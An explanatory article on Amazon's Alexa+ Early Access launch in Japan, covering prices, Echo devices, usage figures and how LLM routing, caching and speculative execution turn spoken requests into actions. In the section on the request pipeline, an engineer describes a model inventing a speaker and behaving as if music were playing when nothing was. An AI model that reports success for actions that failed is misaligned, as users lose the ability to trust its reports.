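# Alexa+ in Japan: Amazon's Early Access Launch of October 2026

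## What Amazon launched in Japan

Alexa+ is the newest version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, a program that answers spoken requests aloud and carries out tasks such as playing a song or switching on a lamp. Amazon presented Alexa+ to the Japanese press in Tokyo on 28 October 2026 and opened it to customers the next day. The service is free during an introductory period called Early Access and will then cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra for Prime members, according to Amazon (2026).

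Early Access is in effect a public trial. Amazon admits customers who own or buy a suitable device, sends invitations in stages and keeps changing the service while people use it. Amazon wants to gather users' reactions and has given no end date, according to 日本時事新聞's *アマゾン、生成AIの「Alexa+」を国内で提供開始 プライム会員は追加料金なし、他は月3000円* (2026), a detailed summary of the company's Japanese press release. Prime, Amazon's paid membership, costs 600 yen a month in Japan and covers delivery, video and other benefits.

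Four Amazon managers spoke at the Tokyo event. Michele Butti is a vice-president of Amazon's international Alexa business, and Gianmaria Visconti manages Alexa in a region that includes Japan and Australia. Mai Maruyama runs the Japanese business for Echo, Amazon's line of smart speakers and displays. Suzuki, a vice-president of Amazon Japan, heads Prime marketing. CoRRiENTE's *アマゾンの生成AIアシスタント「Alexa+」日本上陸。10月29日から早期アクセスが開始* (2026), reported from the venue, describes a mock living room, kitchen and bedroom that Amazon built for demonstrations. One demonstration ended with a booking at a grill restaurant in Ueno, although Amazon lists restaurant booking in Japan as a planned function.

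### From set phrases to free speech

People start a conversation with an Echo speaker by saying a wake word, usually "Alexa". With the earlier Alexa, the version before generative AI, they generally had to repeat the word before each new request. With Alexa+ they say it once and can then ask follow-up questions or change the subject.

The larger difference is how the software handles the words that follow. Goldman (2024) reported in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* that Amazon built the earlier Alexa from small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules. These turned each short request, such as a question about the weather or an order to turn on the lights, into an action that Amazon's engineers had prepared. The method works well for phrases that the engineers foresaw, and customers learned to use them. A former Amazon scientist told Goldman that people had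 been talking in "Alexa language".

Alexa+ uses large language models (LLMs) for this step. An LLM is an AI model that learns to produce language from a large amount of text and can also choose which software tools to call. That text contains many ways of making the same request, so a user's words no longer have to resemble a phrase written in advance. In an example from Amazon's Japanese press release, a user remarks that it is getting hot, and Alexa+ adjusts the air conditioner without being asked to lower the temperature. The user must first connect a compatible air conditioner, or a smart remote control that can operate an older one.

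The air conditioner still accepts only exact instructions, sent through an API, a defined way for one program to ask another to do something. Unlike a hand-written rule, which either fits a request or doesn't, an LLM composes a new response every time, and some of those responses are wrong. A former machine learning scientist at Amazon told Goldman in 2024 that the results were "not consistent enough" for a product that has to work with many different devices. This was one of several problems that kept Amazon from releasing a generative Alexa for well over a year.

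### From the first demonstration to the Japanese launch

Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014 with the first Echo speaker and brought it to Japan in 2017. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on an LLM, and Amazon hurried to catch up. David Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business, showed reporters a generative version of Alexa in September 2023 at Amazon's second headquarters outside Washington. He opened with "Alexa, let's chat", asked about a favourite university football team and had the assistant write a message reminding friends to watch the next game. Amazon said American customers would soon get a free preview.

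By June 2024, Amazon had still not widely released the new Alexa. Goldman interviewed more than a dozen former employees about the reasons. One said the model had failed the company's internal criteria for release. Several pointed to a shortage of training data. Customers had mostly given Alexa short commands, so the staff had to generate artificial conversations to train a model to hold real ones. Amazon had trained its model on 3 trillion tokens (a token is a small unit of text, such as a word), while Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The teams for home control, music and other areas also came into conflict because each wanted to tune the shared model for its own purposes.

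Alexa's existing functions were also a problem. The demonstration had shown conversation, but customers mostly gave commands and expected the device to carry them out. A former manager concluded that Amazon would have to run separate systems for the old and new functions for a while, and recalled that senior managers did not want to consider this.

Amazon said the former employees' details were out of date, that it had access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that it had not put Alexa behind other projects. The witnesses spoke anonymously and no longer worked at Amazon, so it is hard to judge how much each cause contributed to the delay. Amazon (2025) announced Alexa+ on 26 February 2025, seventeen months after Limp's demonstration, and described it as a combination of LLMs with tens of thousands of services and devices. In the accompanying press release, Amazon (2025) said Alexa+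 would launch first in the United States, in English, and later in every country where Alexa was available.

American customers then had nearly a year of Early Access. The general US release came on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). Amazon said at the time, based on its own analysis of its data, that people in the trial still made everyday requests but had begun to move from short, formulaic commands to longer conversations, according to Neowin's *Amazon takes on ChatGPT as Alexa+ rolls out to all U.S. users*.

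Japan is the thirteenth country to get Alexa+. Amazon opened Early Access in Canada in November 2025 and in Mexico in January 2026. The United Kingdom followed in March; Italy and Spain in April; Germany, Austria and France in May; Brazil in June; Australia in August; and India in September. More than ten other countries are due to get it in 2027.

Only the United States and Canada had left Early Access when Japan joined. Canada's trial lasted just under seven months, and Mexico's was still running after more than nine. If Japan's trial is similarly long, the free period will last well into 2027, but Amazon is not obliged to follow the same schedule.

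### What Amazon's usage figures count

Maruyama opened the presentation with figures on how much Japanese customers use Alexa. A near-transcript of the event, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), records three figures, and Amazon's page on the launch adds two more. All five cover a period before Alexa+ opened to the public in Japan, so they measure how people used the earlier Alexa. The daily averages below are calculated by dividing Amazon's totals.

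| What Amazon counted in Japan | Period | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions of every kind | Three years | Nearly 30 billion | About 27 million |
| Smart home actions | Twelve months | Over 2.6 billion | About 7 million |
| Questions | Twelve months | Over 410 million | About 1.1 million |
| Weather checks | Twelve months | Over 270 million | About 740,000 |
| Music on Echo devices | Twelve months | Over 520 million hours | About 1.4 million hours |

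"Interaction" is the broadest of these units. Maruyama gave alarms, weather checks, music, films and calls to grandparents as examples of how people use Alexa, but Amazon did not define the term further. A smart home action is an operation on a connected appliance, such as turning on the air conditioner or turning off a light. The music figure measures playing time rather than requests, so one request can add several hours, even if nobody is listening. Maruyama said the total was equivalent to about 60,000 years of continuous play.

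Smart home actions outnumber questions by more than six to one. If the overall total was spread evenly over the three years, and if Amazon counts each smart home action as one interaction, smart home actions make up roughly a quarter of all interactions and questions about 4 percent. Japanese households have evidently used Alexa much more to control appliances than to answer questions. An assistant that converses better but controls the lights less reliably would be worse for them.

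None of the figures gives the number of active users. Maruyama spoke only of "millions" of customers. An average of 27 million interactions a day could come from three million people making nine requests each or nine million making three. Visconti added that Japanese customers have connected more than 15 million smart home devices, but a single household may own a dozen. Amazon's worldwide figure of over 600 million Alexa devices doesn't show the number of users either, since many homes have several and some devices may sit unused.

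### The case for an assistant that a household shares

Visconti argued for Alexa+ by criticizing other AI products. Most of them, Visconti said, are for individuals, who have to take out a smartphone, tap the screen and open an app, and not everyone in a home finds that easy. Visconti said that by speaking to a voice assistant, children could get help with their homework, and elderly people could get help with taking their medicine or arranging a medical appointment. These examples described an aim, and the partner services Amazon has announced for Japan do not include medical appointments, for instance.

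Amazon calls the broader idea "ambient" AI, meaning an assistant that is available when needed and otherwise unobtrusive. Amazon intends it for moments when a phone is inconvenient, such as leaving the house with full hands, coming home with a list of things to do, or cooking while the family talks.

Amazon says it rebuilt Alexa+ from scratch by combining LLMs with what it had learned from nine years of voice technology. Visconti then named five features: conversing naturally, carrying out tasks, learning a household's preferences, adapting to the way people communicate in Japan, and linking with Japanese companies. The links with Japanese companies were still largely planned on launch day. Amazon intends to add restaurant bookings, food delivery and ticket purchases through local partners over time, but has not given dates.

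The usage figures give the household argument some support. People switch appliances on and off, check the weather and play music in passing, and a speaker in the kitchen suits these tasks better than an app. But Amazon also offers Alexa+ in a phone app and a web browser, where customers use it much like the products Visconti criticised. And while a phone usually belongs to one person, a speaker in the living room has to distinguish between family members before it can consult the right calendar or recommend a dish that the person asking will eat.

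Amazon also has commercial reasons to want a place in the home. Goldman wrote in 2024 that the Alexa division reportedly lost billions of dollars a year, and that Amazon mostly viewed it as a way to keep customers engaged with the company and gather data to target advertising better. In *プライム会員には追加料金なしの生成AI｢Alexa+｣日本上陸､アマゾンはなぜChatGPTと同じ月額3000円のAIを家庭に持ち込むのか*, the technology writer 石井 (2026) asked why Amazon was bringing an AI into the home at 3,000 yen a month, the same price as ChatGPT. In the presentation, Suzuki spoke about what Alexa+ would add to the lives of Prime members. Prime costs a fifth as much as the separate subscription, so the higher price may serve mainly as a reason to join Prime.

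## Who can use Alexa+, on which devices and at what price

According to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, Visconti told the Tokyo audience that Alexa+ would be free for all customers in Japan during Early Access. On its launch page, Amazon says only that it is free for "eligible customers". Amazon doesn't charge the customers it admits, but it decides who gets in and when.

### Two ways into Early Access

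The quicker way to get access is to buy a new Echo that supports Alexa+, a new Fire TV (Amazon's device for watching video on a television) or a television with Fire TV built in. In Japan these televisions come from Panasonic and JVC, but 日本時事新聞 notes that some of their models do not qualify. Amazon's launch page mentions the Fire TV option only for Japan, and lists only a new Echo for the other countries where Early Access is still running.

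People who already own a compatible device don't have to buy anything, but they may have to wait. They can wait for Amazon to contact them or request an invitation on a special page of its Japanese shop. A request puts them in line but doesn't set a date.

The American trial gives some idea of the possible demand in Japan. According to Amazon's guide to its American plans (2026), millions of people quickly asked for access and tens of millions eventually joined. These figures do not measure how long any one person waited.

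Neither route requires Prime. Membership starts to matter when the free period ends.

### The phone app, the browser and alexa.jp

The phone app and the browser version, at alexa.jp, apparently do not offer a way around the invitation. コグレ (2026), in *Amazon、生成AI搭載の「Alexa+」を日本で提供開始*, explains that customers can use them once they have gained access. Amazon's two routes to access both begin with a device, so a person who has only a phone or a laptop seems unable to get access for now.

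Amazon also required a supporting device at the start of the American trial, but dropped the requirement about nine months in, before the trial ended. Harding (2026), in *Amazon Alexa+ released to the general public via an early access website*, reported on 5 January 2026 that anyone could now try Alexa+ at Alexa.com, the American browser version. If Japan followed the same schedule, alexa.jp would open to people without an Echo or a Fire TV in the summer of 2027, but Amazon has not announced this.

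Customers with access can start a conversation on one device and continue it on another, because Alexa+ remembers what they have already discussed. In Amazon's example, someone talks about a recipe with an Echo Show (an Echo with a screen) in the kitchen and continues on a phone away from home. The conversation is evidently tied to the customer's account.

The devices suit different parts of a task. A speaker has no convenient way to take in a document, but コグレ mentions that users can upload a school timetable or an instruction manual to the app and then ask questions about it. At the Tokyo event, Amazon presented comments from Japanese testers. One had uploaded a picture of a school trip schedule, and Alexa+ had entered the dates in the calendar. The tester could then call up the information on other devices. Amazon chose the comments, so this one is evidence that the function has worked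 in a Japanese home, but it doesn't show how often the function fails.

### Echo Time

Amazon put two new Echo devices on sale in Japan on 29 October, the day Early Access opened. People who already own a compatible model don't need either one to use Alexa+. Amazon's page about the Canadian launch lists four earlier devices designed with Alexa+ in mind: the Echo Show 8, the Echo Show 11, the Echo Dot Max and the Echo Studio (Amazon, 2025).

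The Echo Time, the more unusual of the new devices, is a bedside clock that costs 35,980 yen including tax. It is a small half-sphere with a round 3.2-inch touchscreen, and owners can choose from more than 100 combinations of clock design. Its sensors detect whether someone is in the room, measure the temperature and respond to taps on the clock's body, according to CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、スマートクロック「Echo Time」と新型「Echo Dot」発売。睡眠サポートやスマートホーム連携に対応* (2026).

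The clock's main function is to monitor sleep without a watch or a ring. It uses ultrasound, sound too high for people to hear, to detect the sleeper's breathing pattern and distance from the device. Sensors of this type generally send out a signal and measure its reflection, which changes slightly as the sleeper's chest moves with each breath.

The clock uses these readings to choose when to sound the alarm. According to Steele (2026), in *Amazon's Echo Time is a $200 camera-free smart clock built for better*, the alarm goes off within 10 to 60 minutes of the set time, when the clock detects lighter sleep. The screen brightens beforehand, and the sound starts quietly and gets louder each time the user snoozes, up to four times. Owners who have bought a separate smart light can have it come on too. At night the screen dims and can show just the time and the next morning's alarm.

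Steele adds that the US National Sleep Foundation has given the clock's wind-down and wake-up features its SleepMark designation, which represents evidence-based standards of sleep health. The designation is not a medical approval, and Amazon warns that the sleep monitor is not meant to diagnose or treat any condition.

Amazon says it left a camera out of the Echo Time for privacy and sleep, so the device cannot make video calls. Owners can turn the sleep monitor on or off in the Alexa app. It also stops when they switch off the microphone, probably because the microphone picks up the reflected ultrasound. People who don't want a live microphone beside the bed at night cannot use the sleep monitor, the feature they probably bought the clock for.

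The sleep monitor and its alarm need Alexa+, which a buyer could easily miss during the free period. After Early Access, an owner without Prime will have to pay for a subscription to keep them. The subscription costs 3,000 yen a month, or 36,000 yen a year, which is 20 yen more than the clock itself.

### The new Echo Dot

The new Echo Dot is a small, round speaker without a screen. It costs 17,980 yen, half the price of the clock. ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン、Alexa+対応の新型「Echo Dot」と「Echo Time」発売* (2026) confirms both prices.

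This is the first Echo Dot with a smart home hub, which lets lights, air conditioners and other appliances connect directly to the speaker. Amazon says thousands of products are compatible. The built-in hub may save households that are just starting to connect their appliances from needing a separate one, but it is less useful to those that already have one.

The speaker also contains the AZ3, a chip that Amazon designed. Part of the chip runs AI software on the device, which Amazon says suppresses background noise and detects speech more accurately. Like the Echo Time, the speaker can sense whether anyone is in the room and measure the temperature.

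The Echo Dot can also extend a home's Wi-Fi coverage by up to 92 square metres, but only if the home already has a network from eero, Amazon's brand of Wi-Fi equipment. Most of the speaker's new features depend on other equipment in the home.

### What Alexa+ will cost after Early Access

A separate Alexa+ subscription costs 3,000 yen a month, or 36,000 yen a year. Prime costs 600 yen a month, or 7,200 yen a year, but 5,900 yen if paid annually. Alexa+ alone costs five times as much as Prime paid monthly and about six times as much as Prime paid annually.

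Just two months of Alexa+ without Prime cost 6,000 yen, more than a full year of Prime. Even a customer who uses Prime only for Alexa+ saves 30,100 yen a year by paying for an annual membership.

The separate subscription therefore makes sense only for people who cannot or will not join Prime. Other non-members can get Alexa+ by joining Prime for 5,900 yen a year, and existing members pay nothing extra. These are late October 2026 prices, and Amazon could change the Prime fee or the subscription fee before the free period ends.

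Students may get Alexa+ for even less through Prime Student, which costs 300 yen a month, a tenth of the Alexa+ fee. Amazon describes Alexa+ as a benefit for Prime members in general, but students may want to check the terms when charging begins, because not every Prime plan will include it in India. There, Amazon will include Alexa+ in the full Prime plan but charge subscribers to two reduced plans, Prime Lite and Prime Shopping Edition, the same fee as people without Prime.

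Alexa+ alone also costs more than Prime in the United States, but the gap is much smaller. Without Prime, it costs $19.99 a month there, under a plan that Thurrott's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free to Use on Compatible Fire TV Devices* calls Alexa+ Standard. Amazon set the American Prime fee at $14.99 a month or $139 a year in 2022. If those fees still apply, Alexa+ alone costs about 1.3 times as much as Prime by the month and 1.7 times as much by the year. heise online's *Amazon*, a report on the American release, calls the separate plan "a very bad deal" because Prime costs less and also includes faster delivery and Prime Video.

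The Japanese ratio is so much higher because Prime is cheap in Japan, not because Alexa+ is unusually expensive there. At 150 yen to the dollar, for example, Alexa+ would cost $20 a month in Japan and Prime $4.

### Why Amazon might charge more for less

Months before the Japanese launch, Harding concluded in an article on the American prices that Amazon wants Alexa+ to drive people towards Prime, according to Briefly's digest of the article. Alexa+ is also closely tied to Amazon's shop and grocery delivery, so Amazon can also earn money from what people buy through it.

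The argument also applies in Japan, although some of the American businesses behind it don't operate there. A new annual Prime member pays Amazon 5,900 yen a year, while a separate Alexa+ subscriber would pay 36,000 yen. Amazon gives up a lot of money on each person who chooses Prime but would otherwise have paid the higher price. If hardly anyone would have, Amazon loses little subscription revenue and gains members who have a reason to shop there more often.

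Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice-president for Alexa and Echo, said in TechCrunch's *Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S* that Prime now includes "basically a paid tier level of access". Seen this way, the separate price is useful to Amazon even if nobody pays it, because it lets the company present Alexa+ as a benefit worth 3,000 yen a month.

The most likely model for the 3,000 yen price is the ChatGPT fee with which 石井 compared it. If the prices match, customers can see which product to compare Alexa+ with, and a much lower price might have suggested a weaker assistant. The comparison is imperfect because a ChatGPT subscription covers one person, while Amazon's American plans cover everyone in the household. ChatGPT's price also doesn't explain why Amazon would include Alexa+ in a much cheaper membership.

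### How long the free period might last

The table shows when Early Access began in each country and what customers without Prime pay, or will pay, after it ends. Prime members pay nothing extra in any country, except those on India's reduced plans.

| Country | Early Access began | Early Access ended | Monthly price without Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Late March 2025 | 4 February 2026 | $19.99 |
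| Canada | 20 November 2025 | 11 June 2026 | CAD 27.99 plus tax |
| Mexico | 22 January 2026 | No date given | MXN 399 |
| United Kingdom | 19 March 2026 | No date given | £19.99 |
| Italy | 15 April 2026 | No date given | €22.99 |
| Spain | 23 April 2026 | No date given | €22.99 |
| Germany | 7 May 2026 | No date given | €22.99 |
| Austria | 7 May 2026 | No date given | €22.99 |
| France | 26 May 2026 | No date given | €22.99 |
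| Brazil | 18 June 2026 | No date given | BRL 99.90, with 2 TB of photo storage |
| Australia | 6 August 2026 | No date given | AUD 29.99 |
| India | 16 September 2026 | No date given | INR 2,000 |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 | No date given | 3,000 yen |

The first American customers got Alexa+ in late March 2025, about a month after Amazon announced it, according to Thurrott's *Alexa+ Launches in Early Access in Canada*. The American trial therefore lasted a little over ten months, compared with 203 days in Canada. Japan's trial would end around 20 May 2027 if it lasted as long as Canada's, or in early September that year if it lasted as long as the American one.

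However, Canada's trial, the second, may be a poor guide to how long Japan's will last. Amazon ended it on the day it announced that Alexa+ was available in French as well as English. This suggests that Amazon waited until the service was ready for the whole country, which is hard to predict. When Japan's trial began, the British trial had run for more than seven months, longer than Canada's, and Amazon had given no end date for it.

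The date matters mainly to households without Prime, which can use the free months to decide whether Alexa+ is worth the price of a membership. They cannot yet judge the planned restaurant bookings and food deliveries, which are not yet available.

### Whether Japan will get a free version

In the United States, people without Prime can use a free Alexa+ text chat, with usage limits, at Alexa.com and in the phone app. Amazon introduced a similar chat in Canada when Alexa+ left Early Access there. In August 2026, Amazon also made Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States, with or without Prime. TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV* (2026) reports that some advanced features and Alexa+ on Echo devices are still limited to subscribers.

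Amazon has not promised customers in Japan a free chat or free use on Fire TV after Early Access. It may still introduce a free chat, as it did when it began charging in both countries that have completed the trial, but customers buying a device can't be sure of it. If Japan gets the American version of the free chat, it will answer typed questions in the app and the browser, but an Echo Time owner without Prime will still have to pay for the sleep monitor.

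## How a spoken request becomes an answer or an action

A person who tells Alexa+ "It's getting hot" hasn't given a command or named a device. To cool the room, the software has to recognize the words, find out what equipment the home has, choose the right function, send the air conditioner an exact instruction, and then tell the person what it has done. All this should take no more than a second or two.

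The most detailed public account of the process is a talk by three Amazon employees at AWS re:Invent 2025, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Brittany Hurst, who manages AWS's relationship with Amazon's devices division, opened the talk and presented its conclusions. The other speakers were Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+, and Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published an automatically generated transcript, which may contain errors. A second automatic version, also called *AWS re:Invent 2025*, agrees with it on the speakers, the main problems and the techniques.

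Amazon's own publications confirm the outline. In a February 2025 account of the engineering, Amazon wrote that Alexa+ can call several APIs in a row, chooses a model for each request and bases its answers on current information. The talk is the only source for the engineers' failed attempts, and it took place nearly a year before the Japanese launch. The basic design is probably the same in Japan, but Amazon hasn't said whether it uses every technique there.

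### From "It's getting hot" to a cooler room

The process begins when an Echo detects the wake word. Amazon's software immediately looks up the device, its time zone and the customer's account, because the request will probably need them. If the Echo misses the wake word, it does nothing, but it can also mistake a sound from the television for the wake word and start the process when nobody has made a request.

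Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Distance, background noise and other voices can cause errors. The AZ3 chip in the newest Echo devices does some of the speech processing, according to AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*. In Japanese, the words for hot weather and a hot object are both pronounced *atsui* and differ only in writing, so someone at the stove who says *atsui* may mean the room or the frying pan.

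Alexa+'s generative AI runs in Amazon's data centres, according to TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, so the request also depends on the home's internet connection.

Since the remark names no appliance, the model needs facts about the home, such as which room the Echo is in, which air conditioners are connected to the account and perhaps the temperature, which the new Echo Dot can measure. Amazon hasn't said which of these it supplies. In the talk, Rupanagudi gave the similar example of someone saying it looks dark in here. Most people look for a light switch, but an LLM may reason at length and then try to turn on a lamp that the home doesn't have. Alexa+ may also cool an empty bedroom if a family has moved the Echo from there to the study without changing its room in the app.

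An LLM next has to choose an expert, which is Amazon's (2025) name for a group of systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions that carries out a particular type of task. Rupanagudi gave the example of a request for an alert if the family dog had not eaten by noon. Tran said an expert for notifications, reminders or calendars might handle it. "It's getting hot" could similarly lead to home control, the weather forecast or a search for electric fans. Tran considered this routing step probably the most important and the most difficult, because the system can hardly recover from a wrong choice.

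The model also has to choose among the expert's APIs. For an air conditioner, one might switch on the power, another change the target temperature and a third change the fan speed. Lowering the target temperature has no effect if the machine is off. Even a direct command can be ambiguous. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* records that one of the Japanese testers Amazon presented in Tokyo had asked Alexa+ to "lower the air conditioner". This usually refers to the temperature, but it could also mean the fan.

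The API then needs parameters, the details of what it should do. Here they might be the living room air conditioner, cooling mode and 26 degrees. The person mentioned none of these, so the software has to take them from its information about the home, the household's habits or a default setting. A reminder needs more parameters, which Tran listed as the time, the conditions, the frequency, the recipient and the message. One wrong value, such as heating instead of cooling, can make matters worse than doing nothing.

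Conventional software carries out the instruction. A report in The Verge Today compares the LLM to a translator that interprets a person's words and passes the request to systems that behave the same way every time. Those systems can still fail if the Wi-Fi drops out or the air conditioner has no power. Many older air conditioners, which a smart remote controls by infrared, send no confirmation, so the software may be unable to detect whether they have responded.

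When a company has no suitable API, Alexa+ can open the company's website and use it as a person would. This takes many more steps than an API call, and a change to the website's layout can disrupt any of them. Amazon announced the feature in February 2025 but does not mention it on its Japanese launch page.

Finally, Alexa+ says what it has done, in replies that Amazon designed to be shorter on speakers than on large screens. A reply can sound right even when the action has failed. Tran described a model that invents a speaker, sends music to it and behaves as if the music were playing, while the customer hears nothing.

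Amazon promised this kind of understanding long before it could deliver it. In September 2023, it used the remark "I'm cold" to explain how an LLM would use its knowledge of a home to call the right APIs (Amazon, 2023). Its launch page for Japan now lists this ability, along with dimming the lights when someone finds them too bright (Amazon, 2026).

Some vague requests leave the model much more to decide than others. At the Tokyo event, CoRRiENTE saw Alexa+ turn the lights pumpkin orange for Halloween after a request to match the mood of the evening. The model had to choose a suitable colour by itself. In the other demonstration, the words "tidy up" set off a routine, a saved set of actions, that started a robot vacuum cleaner, turned off the lights and played soothing music for a pet. There, the model only had to recognize which routine the person wanted. Amazon staged both demonstrations,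 so they don't show how often such requests succeed in an ordinary home.

### How errors compound

Tran warned that errors compound in a system with this many steps. Amazon has published no accuracy figures, but invented ones can illustrate the effect. Suppose Alexa+ is right 98 percent of the time at each of four steps: choosing the expert, choosing the API, deciding which parameters it needs and finding their values. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right is:

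0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92

About 2 percent of requests fail at each step, so about 8 percent fail overall. Japanese customers carry out about 7 million smart home actions a day, so an 8 percent failure rate would mean more than 500,000 failures daily.

Each of the four steps would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time for the whole sequence to succeed 98 percent of the time. A ten-step task with 98 percent accuracy at each step would succeed only about 82 percent of the time.

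Errors are probably not fully independent. One misheard word can spoil several steps of the same request, and when errors cluster like this, fewer requests fail than the calculation suggests. Alexa+ can also ask for clarification when a request is unclear. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out failures in speech recognition and in the appliance itself.

The earlier Alexa also made mistakes, but its engineers could predict how it would respond to a given phrase. It used pattern matching and intent classification (sorting requests by purpose), according to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025). Tran recalled the team's excitement when the rebuilt system first worked "more often than not". That was still far from good enough for customers, who expect the right music to play on the right speaker every time.

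### Why more information made Alexa+ less accurate

With each request, an LLM receives a prompt containing the user's words. The prompt can also contain instructions, descriptions of the available experts and APIs, facts about the home and parts of earlier conversations. The engineers could change the model's behaviour by changing this text, without retraining the model.

According to Kazuya, the team at first added examples that each paired something a customer might say with the correct API call. The models of the time were less capable than today's, and the examples helped. Whenever the team found a bug, it added another example to fix it, and eventually accuracy fell.

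Tran gave several reasons. The model followed particular examples too closely and handled other requests badly, which Tran called overfitting. A long prompt also made the model more likely to overlook an important instruction. And because the engineers wrote the examples to fix separate bugs, some contradicted each other.

The team removed many of the examples and redesigned the APIs so that their purpose was clear without examples. Unnecessary instructions could do harm even if they were correct. If an API is already named "create reminder", telling the model to use it to create reminders only makes the prompt longer.

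Information about the home caused a similar problem. Alexa+ needs to know which lamps there are when someone asks it to turn on the lights, but the engineers found that including this list in a request for music, where it is irrelevant, made the model less accurate. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because an improvement in one area kept causing trouble in another.

Amazon's engineers call the solution context engineering, which means choosing what information the model gets for each request. They tested what to include and what to leave out, and summarized some of the rest. This is difficult because the software has to judge what a request is about before it can choose the right information. "Play some jazz" is easy to classify, but if someone says "It's getting hot" and the software leaves out the list of air conditioners, the model may just talk about the weather.

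Models also tend to give more weight to instructions near the end of a prompt, so moving a sentence without rewording it can change the result.

### How Amazon reduced the delay

Once the answers were accurate enough, they took too long. People who type to a chatbot can watch the reply appear word by word, but they expect a lamp to come on almost at once. Users still complain about delays, and Futurum Group's *Amazon’s Alexa+ Challenges GPT and Gemini with Voice-First Design* mentions some who reported waiting 10 to 15 seconds for simple tasks such as checking the weather.

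The engineers began with methods that were common before LLMs. One is prefetching, which means loading information the software might need, such as the account and time zone it looks up at the wake word. Another is running independent tasks at the same time. The tester who wanted to lower the air conditioner also asked Alexa+ to turn on a fan. Neither action depends on the other, so the software can send both instructions at once.

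Alexa+ can also start work before the user has finished speaking. In English, the words "let me know when" are enough to suggest that the request is for the reminder expert. Alexa+ probably can't start as early in Japanese, because the verb comes at the end of the sentence, so the word for "let me know" would normally come last.

These methods did not save enough time, so the engineers tried to keep the model's output very short. Models process text in tokens, and Tran said that generating output tokens took orders of magnitude longer than processing input tokens. A model can process the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to produce its reply one token at a time.

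A model often chooses better if it first writes out its reasoning, a technique engineers call chain of thought. But every word of reasoning adds to the customer's wait. Tran said the technique was good for finding faults during development but too slow to leave on in the finished service.

#### Caching and shorter identifiers

Much of the prompt is the same for every request, including the description of Alexa's role and the list of experts. With prompt caching, the system stores the results of processing this text and reuses them. Tran said the technique was not yet available when the team needed it, so Amazon developed it with AWS and the companies that supplied the models. It is now a standard feature of most models.

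The model can reuse stored results only up to the first difference between two prompts. If the first 4,500 tokens of a 5,000-token prompt never change, the model has to process only the last 500 for each new request. If the prompt began with the customer's name instead, the model would have to process nearly everything again. The engineers therefore put stable text at the beginning and changing text at the end. This can conflict with the need to put important instructions near the end, where they affect the output more.

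The team also shortened identifiers, the long codes that distinguish one customer's lamp or air conditioner from another's. The model doesn't need the full code, so the software replaces it with a short substitute and restores the original before calling the API. Amazon calls this minification. It shortens prompts and gives different customers' prompts more text in common, which helps with caching. However, models split text into tokens differently, so a code that takes few tokens in one model may take more in another.

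#### Fewer calls to the model

Calling the model less often had by far the greatest effect. In the original design, a task could require several small APIs, and the model had to select each one in turn. The engineers combined some of these APIs into larger ones that do several things in one call.

For "It's getting hot", the small APIs might find the air conditioner, check whether it is on, start it and set the temperature. A single API for cooling a room could do all this with conventional software after the model makes one choice. This would save time and leave fewer opportunities for error. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, a request with two steps instead of four would succeed 96 percent of the time. But a large API may not suit an unusual request, such as running the fan without cooling.

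Amazon also trained some of the models further for the kinds of requests Alexa customers make. This fine-tuning made them faster than general models.

### Starting an action early

Speculative execution saves time by using two models at once. A small model quickly predicts which expert or API the request needs, and the software starts work on that basis while a larger, more accurate model makes its own choice. If the two agree, the work is already under way. If they disagree, the software discards the early work and follows the larger model.

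In this example with invented times, the small model takes 0.2 seconds, the large model 0.8 seconds and the action 0.5 seconds. The two models make the same choice for 90 percent of requests, and the software doesn't release a result until the large model has confirmed the choice.

| Stage | Large model only | Both models, in agreement | Both models, in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model responds | Not used | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
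| Early action finishes | None | 0.7 s | Discarded |
| Large model responds | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Customer gets the result | 1.3 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s |

The average wait is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.85 seconds, about a third less than the 1.3 seconds for the large model alone. If the models agreed on only half the requests, the average would be 1.05 seconds. A disagreement adds no time in this example, but Amazon has to pay for the computing power of both models and for the discarded work.

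The method is safe only if a wrong guess does no harm. Looking up a forecast or checking a room's temperature changes nothing, so the software can discard the result if the guess was wrong. If the software turns on the wrong lamp, people in the room see it immediately, even if the lamp goes off half a second later. The software also cannot take back a message that someone has already read.

Tran said that APIs suitable for an early start should be "idempotent", free of unintended side effects, or otherwise safe to call or undo. An idempotent action has the same result however many times the software performs it. Setting an air conditioner to 26 degrees is idempotent, but lowering the temperature by one degree is not, because repeating the call lowers it by two. Idempotence protects the customer if the software sends the same instruction twice, but not if it sends the instruction to the wrong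 air conditioner.

If a user says "It's getting hot", Alexa+ could therefore find the air conditioner and read its setting early, then wait for the larger model before changing anything. A restaurant booking can be divided in the same way, because checking for a table is harmless but booking one commits both the customer and the restaurant. In one dialogue at the Tokyo event, Alexa+ checked for a free table and then asked whether to book it. Amazon hasn't said which actions Alexa+ starts early. Restaurant booking is planned for Japan but not yet available there.

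### Grounding answers in current information

To answer a question like "Will it be hot tomorrow?", Alexa+ needs information that an LLM cannot have learned in training. The software retrieves current information and adds it to the prompt, and the model uses it to write an answer. This is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

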